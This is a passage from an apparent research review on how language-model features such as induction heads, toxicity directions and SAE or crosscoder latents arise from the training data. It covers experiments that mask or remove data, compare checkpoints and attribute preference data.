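Wang and Murfet first estimated how changing each token's weight in the loss would affect each attention head. The estimates picked out a group of tokens associated with the induction heads, mostly in text that repeats an earlier phrase. Wang and Murfet then gave these tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weight. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. The experiment had no control that masked random tokens, but raising and lowering the weight had opposite effects, so a general loss of training data is an unlikely explanation.

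Şahin and colleagues used a better control. They trained models with Pythia's 1-billion-parameter design on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. They masked a token if the same pair of tokens had already appeared in the context, as when "Dursleys" follows "the" for a second time. For comparison, they masked the same number of random positions during the first 5,000 steps. On repeated sequences of random tokens, accuracy at step 5,000 was 93.7% with ordinary training, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with targeted masking. By this measure, the choice of which tokens to mask caused almost all of the drop in copying. The main results come from a single seed, though two further runs on different hardware had similar trends.

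Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the induction score rise more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93) but did not significantly change when the rise began (−0.64, p = 0.12). This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that duplicated samples make induction heads form earlier, but the two may be compatible, because a score that rises faster reaches any given level sooner even if the rise begins at the same time. A correlation of −0.64 is also large enough that a test with more models might have detected a real shift.

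Together, the experiments indicate that induction heads depend on repetition in the training text, but not on any particular repetitive documents. It would therefore be more accurate to attribute these heads to a kind of text than to specific documents.

### The link with in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to improve its later predictions. Their score compares the loss late in a passage with the loss near its beginning:

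score = loss at token 500 − average loss over the first 50 tokens

A more negative score means the model benefits more from the earlier text. Deleting the samples that promote induction heads reduced this benefit, and duplicating them increased it. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

They also acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Changing the training data could have affected the heads and in-context learning separately. For instance, repetitive text might improve other components that also help with long passages. The influence scores cannot rule this out because they cover only the target head's weights.

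Şahin and colleagues give a more specific reason for caution. In their masked models, a nearly identical score got worse over training, but the models could still learn tasks from examples when the answer was not in the prompt, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after two other countries and their capitals. Across 34 such tasks, average accuracy was 19.5% with masking and 20.6% without. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the masked model scored 22.1% and the unmasked model 15.1%.

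Şahin and colleagues then calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden improvement during ordinary training disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The usual score therefore seems to mainly measure copying. If so, Chen and colleagues have good evidence that the same data promotes induction heads and copying from context, but much weaker evidence about in-context learning in general.

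### Adding toxic text to OLMo-1B

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the data for a concept and measured the model's internal representation of it. They started from the idea that a concept with little training data may have to share its direction with other concepts. They measured this as entanglement, the largest overlap between a feature's direction v and that of any other feature:

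entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v has length 1, so entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that points in the same direction as another or in exactly the opposite direction. In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, increasing the data for rare features reduced their entanglement until it approached the average for the other features.

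Li and colleagues then trained OLMo-1B models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added text from the forum 4chan, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds for each mixture. To compare the 0% and 25% models, they trained a linear classifier on the output of every attention head to tell toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was an estimated 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher for the 25% model. This difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate.

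They also identified the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 of these were toxic words in the model trained on C4 alone, compared with 11 in the model also trained on 4chan text. They did not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled there rests on indirect evidence.

The extra data also made toxicity easier to control. Li and colleagues steered each model by shifting the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity, then rated the text it produced from 0 to 100:

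| Model | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| With 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering, which gave the 4chan model its score of 2.6, harmed that model's predictions more than the other model's.

These results suggest that 4chan text strengthened a toxicity feature, but not that it created one. Steering also worked on the model trained on C4 alone, so that model must have had some usable direction for toxicity. This is unsurprising, since C4 still contains some toxic text after filtering.

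It is also unclear whether toxicity was the relevant property of the added text. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so models with more 4chan text also had more training data overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The added text was also informal and conversational, as well as toxic. Adding the same amount of text from a more polite forum would help separate these explanations.

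### Experiments that measured only behaviour

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from acquiring knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated some of the remaining text.

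The filtered models did much worse on questions about the filtered topics, without any observed loss of unrelated abilities. The difference persisted through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This makes it less likely that the knowledge was present but suppressed, since a little further training often restores suppressed abilities. But O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their internal features. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so they may still have had many of the more general biological features.

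O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly so that others could study how removing data affects a model's internal mechanisms. Researchers could use them to compare features without paying for pretraining, but the filter also removed text outside the target topic. For a later stage of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. A classifier that checked the flagged documents cleared almost half of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. If a biology feature were missing from a model with the stricter filter, the cause might be the loss of ordinary scientific text.

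Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, made a much narrower change by removing phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words and replaced them with repeats of other text to keep the number of tokens the same. They tested whether models preferred new examples of the construction to four ungrammatical versions. A model that guessed would prefer the correct version to all four 6.25% of the time.

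Accuracy averaged about 70% for models trained on the full corpus and 47% for those trained without the examples, with three seeds in each condition. The examples therefore contributed to accuracy, but almost two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained without them. Misra and Mahowald measured only sentence probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the models.

To find out where the remaining ability came from, they also removed phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". The models then gave lower scores to the rare construction. Removing about nine times as many random sentences had less effect. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although these look very similar to the target. It would have been hard to guess from the wording alone which related phrases mattered.

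### When a feature survives deletion

If a feature survives the removal of its supposed source, that does not necessarily refute the origin claim, because the search may have missed some of the relevant documents. Misra and Mahowald's search found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, so some probably remained in the corpus. To test whether this mattered, they assumed they had missed 300, replaced 300 of the original phrases with versions in a scrambled order, such as "a five beautiful days", and retrained. The models did not learn the scrambled order noticeably better, so a few hundred missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

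Şahin and colleagues' masking rule missed near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Copying accuracy was 66% lower than with ordinary training under this rule, and 89% lower when similar tokens were masked too. However, the wider rule masked 52.5% of tokens, so some of the further drop may have come from losing more training signal.

A feature can also persist after its direct evidence is removed because indirect evidence remains. For example, the circle of months in word embeddings persisted after researchers erased the co-occurrences between months. Researchers can test for this by removing the suspected indirect sources too, as Misra and Mahowald did. If this weakens the feature more than removing the same amount of random data does, those sources probably helped to sustain it.

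If removing documents seems to have no effect, the test may also be too weak to detect one. The removal may change how quickly a feature forms without changing the finished model, or other components may compensate for the measured one. A measurement near its maximum can't distinguish a strong feature from a slightly weaker one. It helps to remove increasing shares of the documents, such as 10%, 50% and 100%, and look for a steady trend. Researchers can also make a change that should certainly have an effect, such as masking all copyable tokens, and check for induction heads. If the test doesn't detect that effect, its failure to detect a smaller one is little evidence that the smaller one is absent.

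A feature may depend partly on the model's random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained copy of the same model. The highest induction score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the strongest in the trained model. These scores are far below those of a real induction head, but the effect may help explain why some traces survived the masking.

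A feature's disappearance also needs checking, because deleting the data may have damaged the model more generally. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, validation loss at step 5,000 was 3.76 after targeted masking and 2.70 after random masking. Worse predictions of repeated text would account for at least some of this gap. For other kinds of feature, researchers should check that unrelated features remained intact.

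Matlin and colleagues argue that a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation that motivated it, and the change may have worked for a different reason. For example, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using examples that a model could also classify by counting the brackets. They added strings intended to make counting harder to learn, and more models learned to check nesting, as they had hoped. But their measurements indicated that the new strings had instead made checking nesting easier to learn.

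### Why retraining tests of SAE latents are difficult

No published study appears to have removed a concept's documents from pretraining and then measured the corresponding SAE latent. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses SAEs to study a related question, how training on generated text changes a model's representations.

Researchers have to decide which SAE to use on the retrained model. If they keep the original, they may wrongly conclude that the feature has disappeared when only its direction has changed.

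Training a new SAE on the retrained model avoids this problem, but latents vary so much between SAE seeds that one can disappear even when the language model hasn't changed. The new SAE's performance would not reveal this. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the language model kept 99.5% of its predictive performance when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE trained on 5 million activations, and 99.7% when the SAE was trained on 500 million, although SAEs trained on such different amounts of data can have very different latents.

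SAEs often miss rare features, so removing the documents from the SAE's training text as well could by itself make the SAE miss the concept. Researchers should therefore train all the SAEs on the same text, including the documents they removed from the language model's training.

A fixed probe is a simpler measurement. Before retraining, researchers choose a set of labelled texts, such as passages that do and do not discuss chess. In every model, they train the same kind of linear classifier on the same layer and test it on the same held-out passages. The classifier can find the concept along whatever direction the model uses, and training it is much more repeatable than training an SAE with thousands of latents. Li and colleagues' toxicity classifiers are an example. Chen and colleagues' test with repeated random tokens has a similar advantage because it measures an attention pattern, which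 requires no SAE.

A probe might detect chess from words such as "bishop" and "checkmate" even in an untrained model, so its accuracy on that model should be the baseline. Probes test whether a concept is present in the activations. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information or that a particular latent represents the concept.

The two methods are therefore most useful together. Suppose researchers remove the chess documents, retrain with several seeds, and train several SAEs on each model. If both the probe's accuracy and the share of SAEs with a chess latent fall much more than they do after random removal, the removed documents probably helped form the feature. If the latent disappears but the probe works as well as before, the model still encodes the concept in some form. The SAEs may be dividing up the activations differently, or the model may be representing chess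 differently, and researchers would need to examine which directions the probe relies on.

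## Comparing when a feature appears with what the model had read

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but an ordinary training run also provides some evidence about where features come from, because the model reads its corpus gradually. If the developers publish checkpoints and the order of the data, researchers can count how many passages about a concept the model had read by each checkpoint and check whether that checkpoint has the feature. A feature that depends on those passages should appear only after the model has read enough of them.

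This test is better at refuting a claim about where a feature came from than at confirming one. A chess feature that is present before the model reads its first chess document can't have come from chess documents. If the feature appears later, it could have come from them or from anything else the model learned in the meantime. Recording when features appear is still useful, because the finished model doesn't contain that information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, Saphra argued in 2023 that researchers who study only the final checkpoint risk misjudging where a structure came from and what it does.

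### How a crosscoder dates a feature

Researchers could train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards, but differences between SAE seeds could then look like changes in the model. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through all of them and combines their activations into one sparse code. With three checkpoints:

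f = ReLU(M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + M₃x₃ + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three checkpoints' activations on the same token, and each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix M. Each also has its own decoder D, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared code:

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁

A latent therefore has one activation per token but a separate direction at every checkpoint. The sparsity penalty is each latent's activation times the length of its direction, summed over all latents and checkpoints. Longer directions increase the penalty, so training shrinks a latent's direction towards zero at any checkpoint where it doesn't help reconstruction. If the lengths at steps 0, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 are 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.0, the feature probably formed between steps 500 and 2,000.

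Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They used linear probes to predict whether a latent was active, given the activations from one checkpoint. The probe's error tended to be smaller at checkpoints where the latent's direction vector was longer, and the correlation between length and error averaged −0.87.

Length indicates when a feature is present, but not when the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimate a latent's effect at each checkpoint, meaning how much its removal would weaken the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then calculate each checkpoint's share:

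relative effect at one checkpoint = |effect there| ÷ sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

If a latent's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.28, its relative effects are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, which would date its main contribution to the last checkpoint. Relative effects do not show how large the effects are, or whether the latent helps or harms the right answer. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the first problem by analysing only the latents with the largest effects. They estimate effects from gradients instead of removing each latent, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee a causal relationship.

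### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit and colleagues studied three models of about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer. For Pythia and OLMo, they used text from each model's own corpus. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. They picked checkpoints around sudden changes in accuracy or activations. Pythia's accuracy, for example, rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

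In Pythia, the latents that mattered early mostly detected particular tokens, and those that mattered later detected grammatical categories:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
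| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

New latents kept gaining influence after accuracy had levelled off, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed much of the change. OLMo showed a similar pattern over a longer period. In BLOOM, many early latents responded to one language, while later ones more often responded to several.

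Exposure can't explain these dates. Prepositions make up roughly a tenth of English text, so Pythia must have read tens of millions of them within its first billion tokens. The model may have had to learn something else first, or it may have represented prepositions early but not used them for agreement until later. A latent for "man" has relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model is unlikely to have forgotten the word and relearned it, so other latents probably served the same function in between.

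### Most features start at about the same time

Ge and colleagues used many more checkpoints, 32 of Pythia's 154, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 latents on Pythia-160M and 32,768 on Pythia-6.9B. Some latents were already present at random initialization and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when Pythia had been trained on about 2 billion tokens.

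This common starting point makes it harder to use timing as evidence. By step 1,000, a concept that appears once per million tokens has come up about 2,000 times, and one that appears once per thousand tokens has come up 2 million times. If exposure alone determined when a feature starts, features for very common concepts should start much earlier than the rest. Ge and colleagues found the same turning point in two other Pythia seeds and in a GPT-2 model, and when they trained the crosscoder on different text. Something about training in general, rather than the data for each concept, seems to determine when most features start.

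After that, the times at which features appear vary more. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in when features peak.

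A crosscoder can also give the wrong date by splitting one feature into several latents. Three latents in Pythia-160M responded to long passages with repeated text, each during a different part of training. Someone who looked only at the last one would date the feature far too late. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare, but found more splitting in larger dictionaries.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead used separate SAEs at seven checkpoints and matched latents that were active on the same tokens. In two Pythia models, the rate at which new latents appeared fell about 40-fold during the first 1,000 steps. Of the 51 especially persistent latents the paper identified in Pythia-160M, 37 were present by step 1,000 and about a third were weakly active at step 0. No training document can explain activity at step 0, though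 training may have strengthened it.

We can learn little about rare concepts from these results, because Stecher and colleagues counted only latents active on at least 0.5% of their sample. They also trained each SAE on 256,000 activations, far fewer than latents needed to stabilize in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, so some features may only seem to appear or disappear because of the SAEs.

### Why a feature can have several dates

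A model may represent something before using it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal directions became readable first, and that pushing activations along them changed the output as expected only later. It found no case of the reverse order. A description claim can therefore have an earlier date than a use claim.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the final activations could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy in choosing between verb forms was still at chance. Part of the reason for this gap is that the model also has to learn the readout, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token.

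He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. All three had the same starting weights and read the same data in the same order. As the learning rate rose from a quarter of its normal value to four times normal, the step at which the readout's features typically peaked fell from 128 to 32. These were features of the readout's weights, not of activations, and each model was trained only once. Still, the experiment shows that the step at which features peak can change by a factor of four with no change to the data.

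### Entity comparison in OLMo-2

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's behaviour with what it had read so far. They asked it questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by choosing the name it has read more often, by favouring the first or last name in the prompt, or by comparing the actual areas.

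Their nine tasks cover the area of countries, the area and population of US states, people's birth years, the release year and box office of films, and the endowment, founding year and student numbers of US universities. Each task also has a reversed version, such as asking for the smaller country, which makes 18 variants. For every checkpoint, they used the Batch Search method of Merullo and colleagues to count how often each name had appeared in the training data up to that point.

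They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choices from the ratio of the two names' counts, the order of the names, and the ratio of the true values. A predictor's drop-one accuracy is how much the regression's accuracy falls without it. If the regression predicts 78% of the model's choices with all three predictors and 66% without the count ratio, the drop-one accuracy of the count ratio is 12 percentage points. Drop-one accuracy measures how much a predictor helps explain the model's choices, whether or not those choices are correct.

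In OLMo-2 32B, frequency was the most important predictor for 15 of the 18 variants at the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens. These included eight of the nine reversed variants, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The reversed variants help distinguish a preference for frequent names from knowledge of area, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Later in training, position tended to become the most important predictor, followed by the true values, although some tasks skipped a phase or never reached the last one. For country area, the true values became most important after about 400 billion tokens in the 32B model and 1 trillion in the 13B model, but never in the 1B and 7B models.

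The frequency phase was brief even at the earliest public checkpoints, which suggested that it began before them. OLMo-2 1B's first public checkpoint comes after about 3 billion tokens, so Chan and colleagues reran the official training from random weights for 1,000 steps and tested the model every 200. Frequency was the strongest predictor at all five points in seven of the nine tasks. Its importance ranged from 21.3 points for the area of states at step 200 to 0.6 for the release year of films. The true values were the strongest predictor in the other two tasks, probably because of noise, since the 1B model remains poor at both even after full training.

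### Changing the amount of relevant data

Chan and colleagues also trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus varying amounts of synthetic comparison sentences. This comes close to a direct test of the link between exposure and timing:

| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens of them over the whole run | When true values begin to predict answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never |
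| 0.01% | 0.2 million | Never |
| 0.1% | 2 million | Around step 2,500 |
| 1% | 20 million | Within the first 1,000 steps |

With 1%, the true values also predicted the model's answers on pairs of countries that were not compared in the synthetic sentences it had read, so it had not just memorised the pairs.

Chan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a critical density of relevant text, but a critical total amount would fit equally well. The 0.1% model had read about 660,000 tokens of comparison sentences by step 2,500, and the 0.01% model never reached that amount. Training the 0.01% model for about 25,000 steps instead of 7,560 would help separate the two explanations. A critical total would also agree with the frequency thresholds for linear maps, which hold at any stage of training.

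In another experiment, the researchers selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, and the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. This is evidence that frequency causes the preference, but the selection also changed the text's topics. All these experiments measured answers, so they don't show whether the models had an internal feature for frequency or area.

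### Why ordinary training runs are weak tests

Developers usually shuffle their corpora, so mentions of nearly every concept accumulate at a steady rate as the model reads more tokens. If chess is mentioned once per million tokens and a chess feature appears after 10 billion tokens, the model has read about 10,000 mentions of chess by then. It has also read nearly 10 billion tokens about other things and become better at most tasks. The samples that most influenced induction heads were also spread evenly over training, so there was no burst of data to compare with the heads' appearance.

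Comparing several concepts gives a more specific prediction. If each feature needs 10,000 mentions, concepts with 10, 1 and 0.1 mentions per million tokens should produce features after 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens. This roughly fits the evidence on word learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that corpus frequency is the main predictor of the order in which language models learn words. But rare concepts may also be harder to learn. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that models acquire skills in a consistent order because some skills build on others. If that order stays the same when the corpus changes, it can't be evidence about particular documents.

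Knowing exactly when a model read about a fact does not fully explain when it learns or forgets that fact. Gottesman and colleagues can trace every mention of an entity to a training step, and they tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. Between tests, the model sometimes learned facts mentioned ten times or fewer and forgot others mentioned more than 1,000 times. It learned the largest share of facts in the final interval, after plenty of earlier exposure.

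Widely spaced checkpoints also make it hard to date a feature's appearance precisely. In the OLMo crosscoders, the last two checkpoints are at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and the number of times the model has read a concept rises about 90-fold between them. Ge and colleagues could not repeat their analysis on OLMo because its public checkpoints start too late. Rerunning the start of training, as Chan and colleagues did, can supply early checkpoints with little compute, since 1,000 steps are about 0.05% of OLMo-2 1B's main training stage.

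### Data orders that would give a sharper test

A concept that enters the training data late allows a much stronger prediction. If the model reads nothing about chess in the first half of training, it should have no chess feature during that half, however capable it has become. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) trained models on invented biographies in which people's jobs and other details change between 2000 and 2024. When models read the records in chronological order, their accuracy for each year peaked just after they had read about it, then fell as they read about later years. Models that read the same records in random order did well on all years within the first pass. The order of the data therefore affected when the models knew each fact, but Zhao and Zhu did not examine features.

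Models trained on dated text allow a more natural version of this comparison. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained further on newer text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly checkpoints from 2013 to 2024, with up to 4 billion parameters. A feature specific to COVID-19 should be missing from the 2019 checkpoints and present by 2021. Researchers would also need to run text about COVID-19 through the older checkpoints, since a general feature for epidemics might already respond to it. They would need to check the date filtering too, because a web page with an old date can contain newer text.

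*Fresh in memory* (2025) shows that after a model is fine-tuned on several groups of invented names in turn, its activations line up by how recently it trained on each group. A probe for a concept that appears late in the data, such as COVID-19, might therefore partly detect recent training. An unrelated concept introduced at the same time would provide a control. The stage of training can also matter. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), abstract data helped most before language training, less during it, and not at all on average afterwards. A concept that produces no feature when it arrives late might have produced one earlier.

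Many fully open models already change their data mixture in a final stage of pretraining. Researchers could choose a concept that becomes much more common at that point and a control concept whose rate stays the same, then measure both before and after:

effect = change for the concept − change for the control

If a probe's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85 for the concept and from 0.72 to 0.76 for the control, the effect is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. Subtracting the control's gain removes improvements that both concepts share, including those from the lower learning rate developers often use in this stage. None of the crosscoder studies used such a change to test where a feature came from.

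The clearest test would train two models on the same documents in different orders. The chess documents would come in the first half of training for one model and in the second half for the other, with other text swapped to fill the gaps. General competence should rise at a similar pace in both. If the chess feature appeared early in the model trained on chess early, and late in the other, the chess documents would be by far the most likely cause.

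## Applying the findings to models whose training data is secret

The developers of the most capable language models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't directly test claims about where those models' features came from. Fully open models help only indirectly. A general pattern found in them, such as sparse autoencoders missing rare features, may hold for closed models too, and researchers can calibrate a method on an open model before trying it on a closed one.

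### Predicting corpus counts from linear maps

Merullo and colleagues tried such a method. They had found that common terms tend to have good linear maps (LREs), so the quality of a map should indicate how often its terms occur in the training text. They fitted a random forest of 100 decision trees, whose predictions are averaged. Each tree sorts examples by a series of thresholds, such as whether causality is above 0.8, and predicts a typical count for each resulting group.

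The inputs included faithfulness, causality and a stricter causality score, which counts an edit only if the intended answer becomes the model's top prediction. For comparison, a second forest used only the model's accuracy on the prompt and the probability it gave to the correct answer. A forest's prediction counted as accurate if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

On relations held out from the fitting, the LRE scores gave accurate object counts for OLMo-7B about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than the second forest. The stricter causality score contributed most. Merullo and colleagues then fitted the forest on one model and predicted counts in the other model's corpus:

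| Prediction | LRE scores | Probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts for GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object counts for OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject–object pairs for GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pairs for OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Only the first row is a clear success. The figures for pairs are higher, but so is the baseline, because most pairs have similar counts. For pairs in OLMo-7B's corpus, predicting from the LRE scores was barely better than guessing the mean.

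Some errors are very large. Using the map from people to their mothers, the forest predicted that "Princess Diana" appears 131 times in GPT-J's corpus when the subject was Prince Harry, and 5,826 times when it was Prince William. The true count is 27,094. It predicted 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, which appears 2,817 times. For the language of Brazil, it predicted 845,406 mentions of Portuguese, which appears 561,005 times. The forest did better on relations similar to those it was fitted on, such as ones about countries.

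The Diana example suggests a check that doesn't require access to the corpus. A name has only one true count, so if predictions from different subjects disagree by a factor of 44, at least one is badly wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the predictions could share the same error.

Extending the method to much larger corpora is also a problem. Merullo and colleagues multiplied each prediction by the ratio of the two models' training tokens, which assumes that map quality depends on the rate of mentions. Their threshold results suggest that the total number of mentions matters more. The Pile is about a fifth of the size of OLMo-7B's training data, so scaling changes predictions by a factor of about five, a difference that the factor-of-ten test could easily miss. For a model trained on 50 times as many tokens as the one used for fitting, scaling would change predictions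 by a factor of 50, far more than the allowed error.

Even when a prediction is accurate, a predicted count of 3,000 is compatible with a true count anywhere from 300 to 30,000, which includes values on both sides of the threshold for a good linear map. Predicted counts also can't confirm the feature they come from, because that would use the same measurement twice. The method is better suited to auditing a corpus, such as estimating whether a model's training data included much Java code. Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions without other information.

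### How closed models differ

Calculating an LRE requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method on models available only through an interface. Those are often the largest models, and few experiments on open models have gone above 10 billion parameters. OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B for good linear maps, but nobody knows whether the threshold keeps falling with size. Researchers could test this on Marin's 535-billion-parameter model.

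Some behaviour of closed models may be missing from the available open ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a habitual construction in Mandarin text written by language models. Models accessed through an interface used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve open checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The difference could come from size, training data or later training. A researcher looking for a feature behind the habit would probably have little to study in those ten checkpoints.

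The mixture of training data is another unknown. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. None of the 27 open-weight releases met more than 10 criteria, and none adequately described how its corpus was divided among subject areas. Disclosure doesn't reliably improve over time. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. The most commonly disclosed fact about open-weight corpora was their size, which helps scale a predicted count but doesn't show whether chess or chemistry is unusually common.

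Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, makes a feature's origins harder to trace even when the data is public. If a model learns a feature from a pattern in synthetic stories, researchers can find the stories and retrain without them, but the pattern may come from the secret corpus of the model that wrote them. Developers of closed models may train on large amounts of synthetic text, and a researcher comparing a closed model with an open one would need to know how much.

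### Features that form or change after pretraining

A feature in a finished chatbot may have originated after pretraining, because the model has gone through several later training stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers, preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that the model generates itself. The boundary between pretraining and these later stages is blurry. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate stage that mixes general text with code, mathematics and material already formatted as instructions.

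If a probe finds the concept in the base model, later training stages did not create the information, though they may have changed how the model uses it. Researchers can look for new features without choosing a concept in advance by training crosscoders on the model's activations from before and after a stage.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools. Their crosscoder reserved some latents for each model and let both models use the rest. In a test with 40 prompts, the RL model named a suitable tool 65 percentage points more often when they strongly amplified one of its reserved latents.

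This shows that the model responds to the latent's direction, but not that RL created the feature, because the crosscoder's design prevents a reserved latent from contributing to the base model. Amplifying 38 shared latents worked almost as well, with a gain of 62.5 points. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoder also raised the base model's score from 0% to an average of 6.8%. The base model may already have had some relevant information, or the crosscoder, which was trained on both models, may have added it.

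Ordinary crosscoders can also make old features look new. A sparsity penalty can shrink a latent's direction to zero for the base model even if that model represents the concept, or the crosscoder can use different latents for the same concept in the two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports an extreme case in a small Qwen model fine-tuned for reasoning, where 58 of the 59 reasoning latents that seemed to exist only after fine-tuning showed signs of these errors. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents directly, instead of using the penalty, produced no such false cases.

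### Tracing a change to preference data

Retraining takes much less compute for later training stages, because researchers can start from a checkpoint just before the stage and repeat only that part. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example with OLMo 2 7B. The model usually refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but it complied with them more often after preference training.

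The researchers averaged the difference between activations on the new and old responses, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between their preferred and rejected answers matched that average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the stage reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out data from the four most problematic models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

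These results support a claim about where the behaviour came from, but the direction behind it may be older. Pushing the earlier checkpoint's activations along the same direction also made it comply, again only when the formatting instruction was present. Preference training may therefore have changed how readily the model used an existing direction instead of creating one. Researchers would have to examine the preceding training stages to find where the direction came from.

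The same approach can work on models with secret pretraining data if the data used in later training is public. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applies open preference data to Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. It uses the concepts a model represents while processing the data to predict which behaviours training will strengthen, and reports an R² of 0.9 between predicted and actual changes. To test the method on a known cause, the researchers added goblins to some answers in the data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses, and the method identified the altered data. An outside group can therefore test claims about which data caused a behaviour in a training stage it runs itself, even when it knows little about earlier stages.

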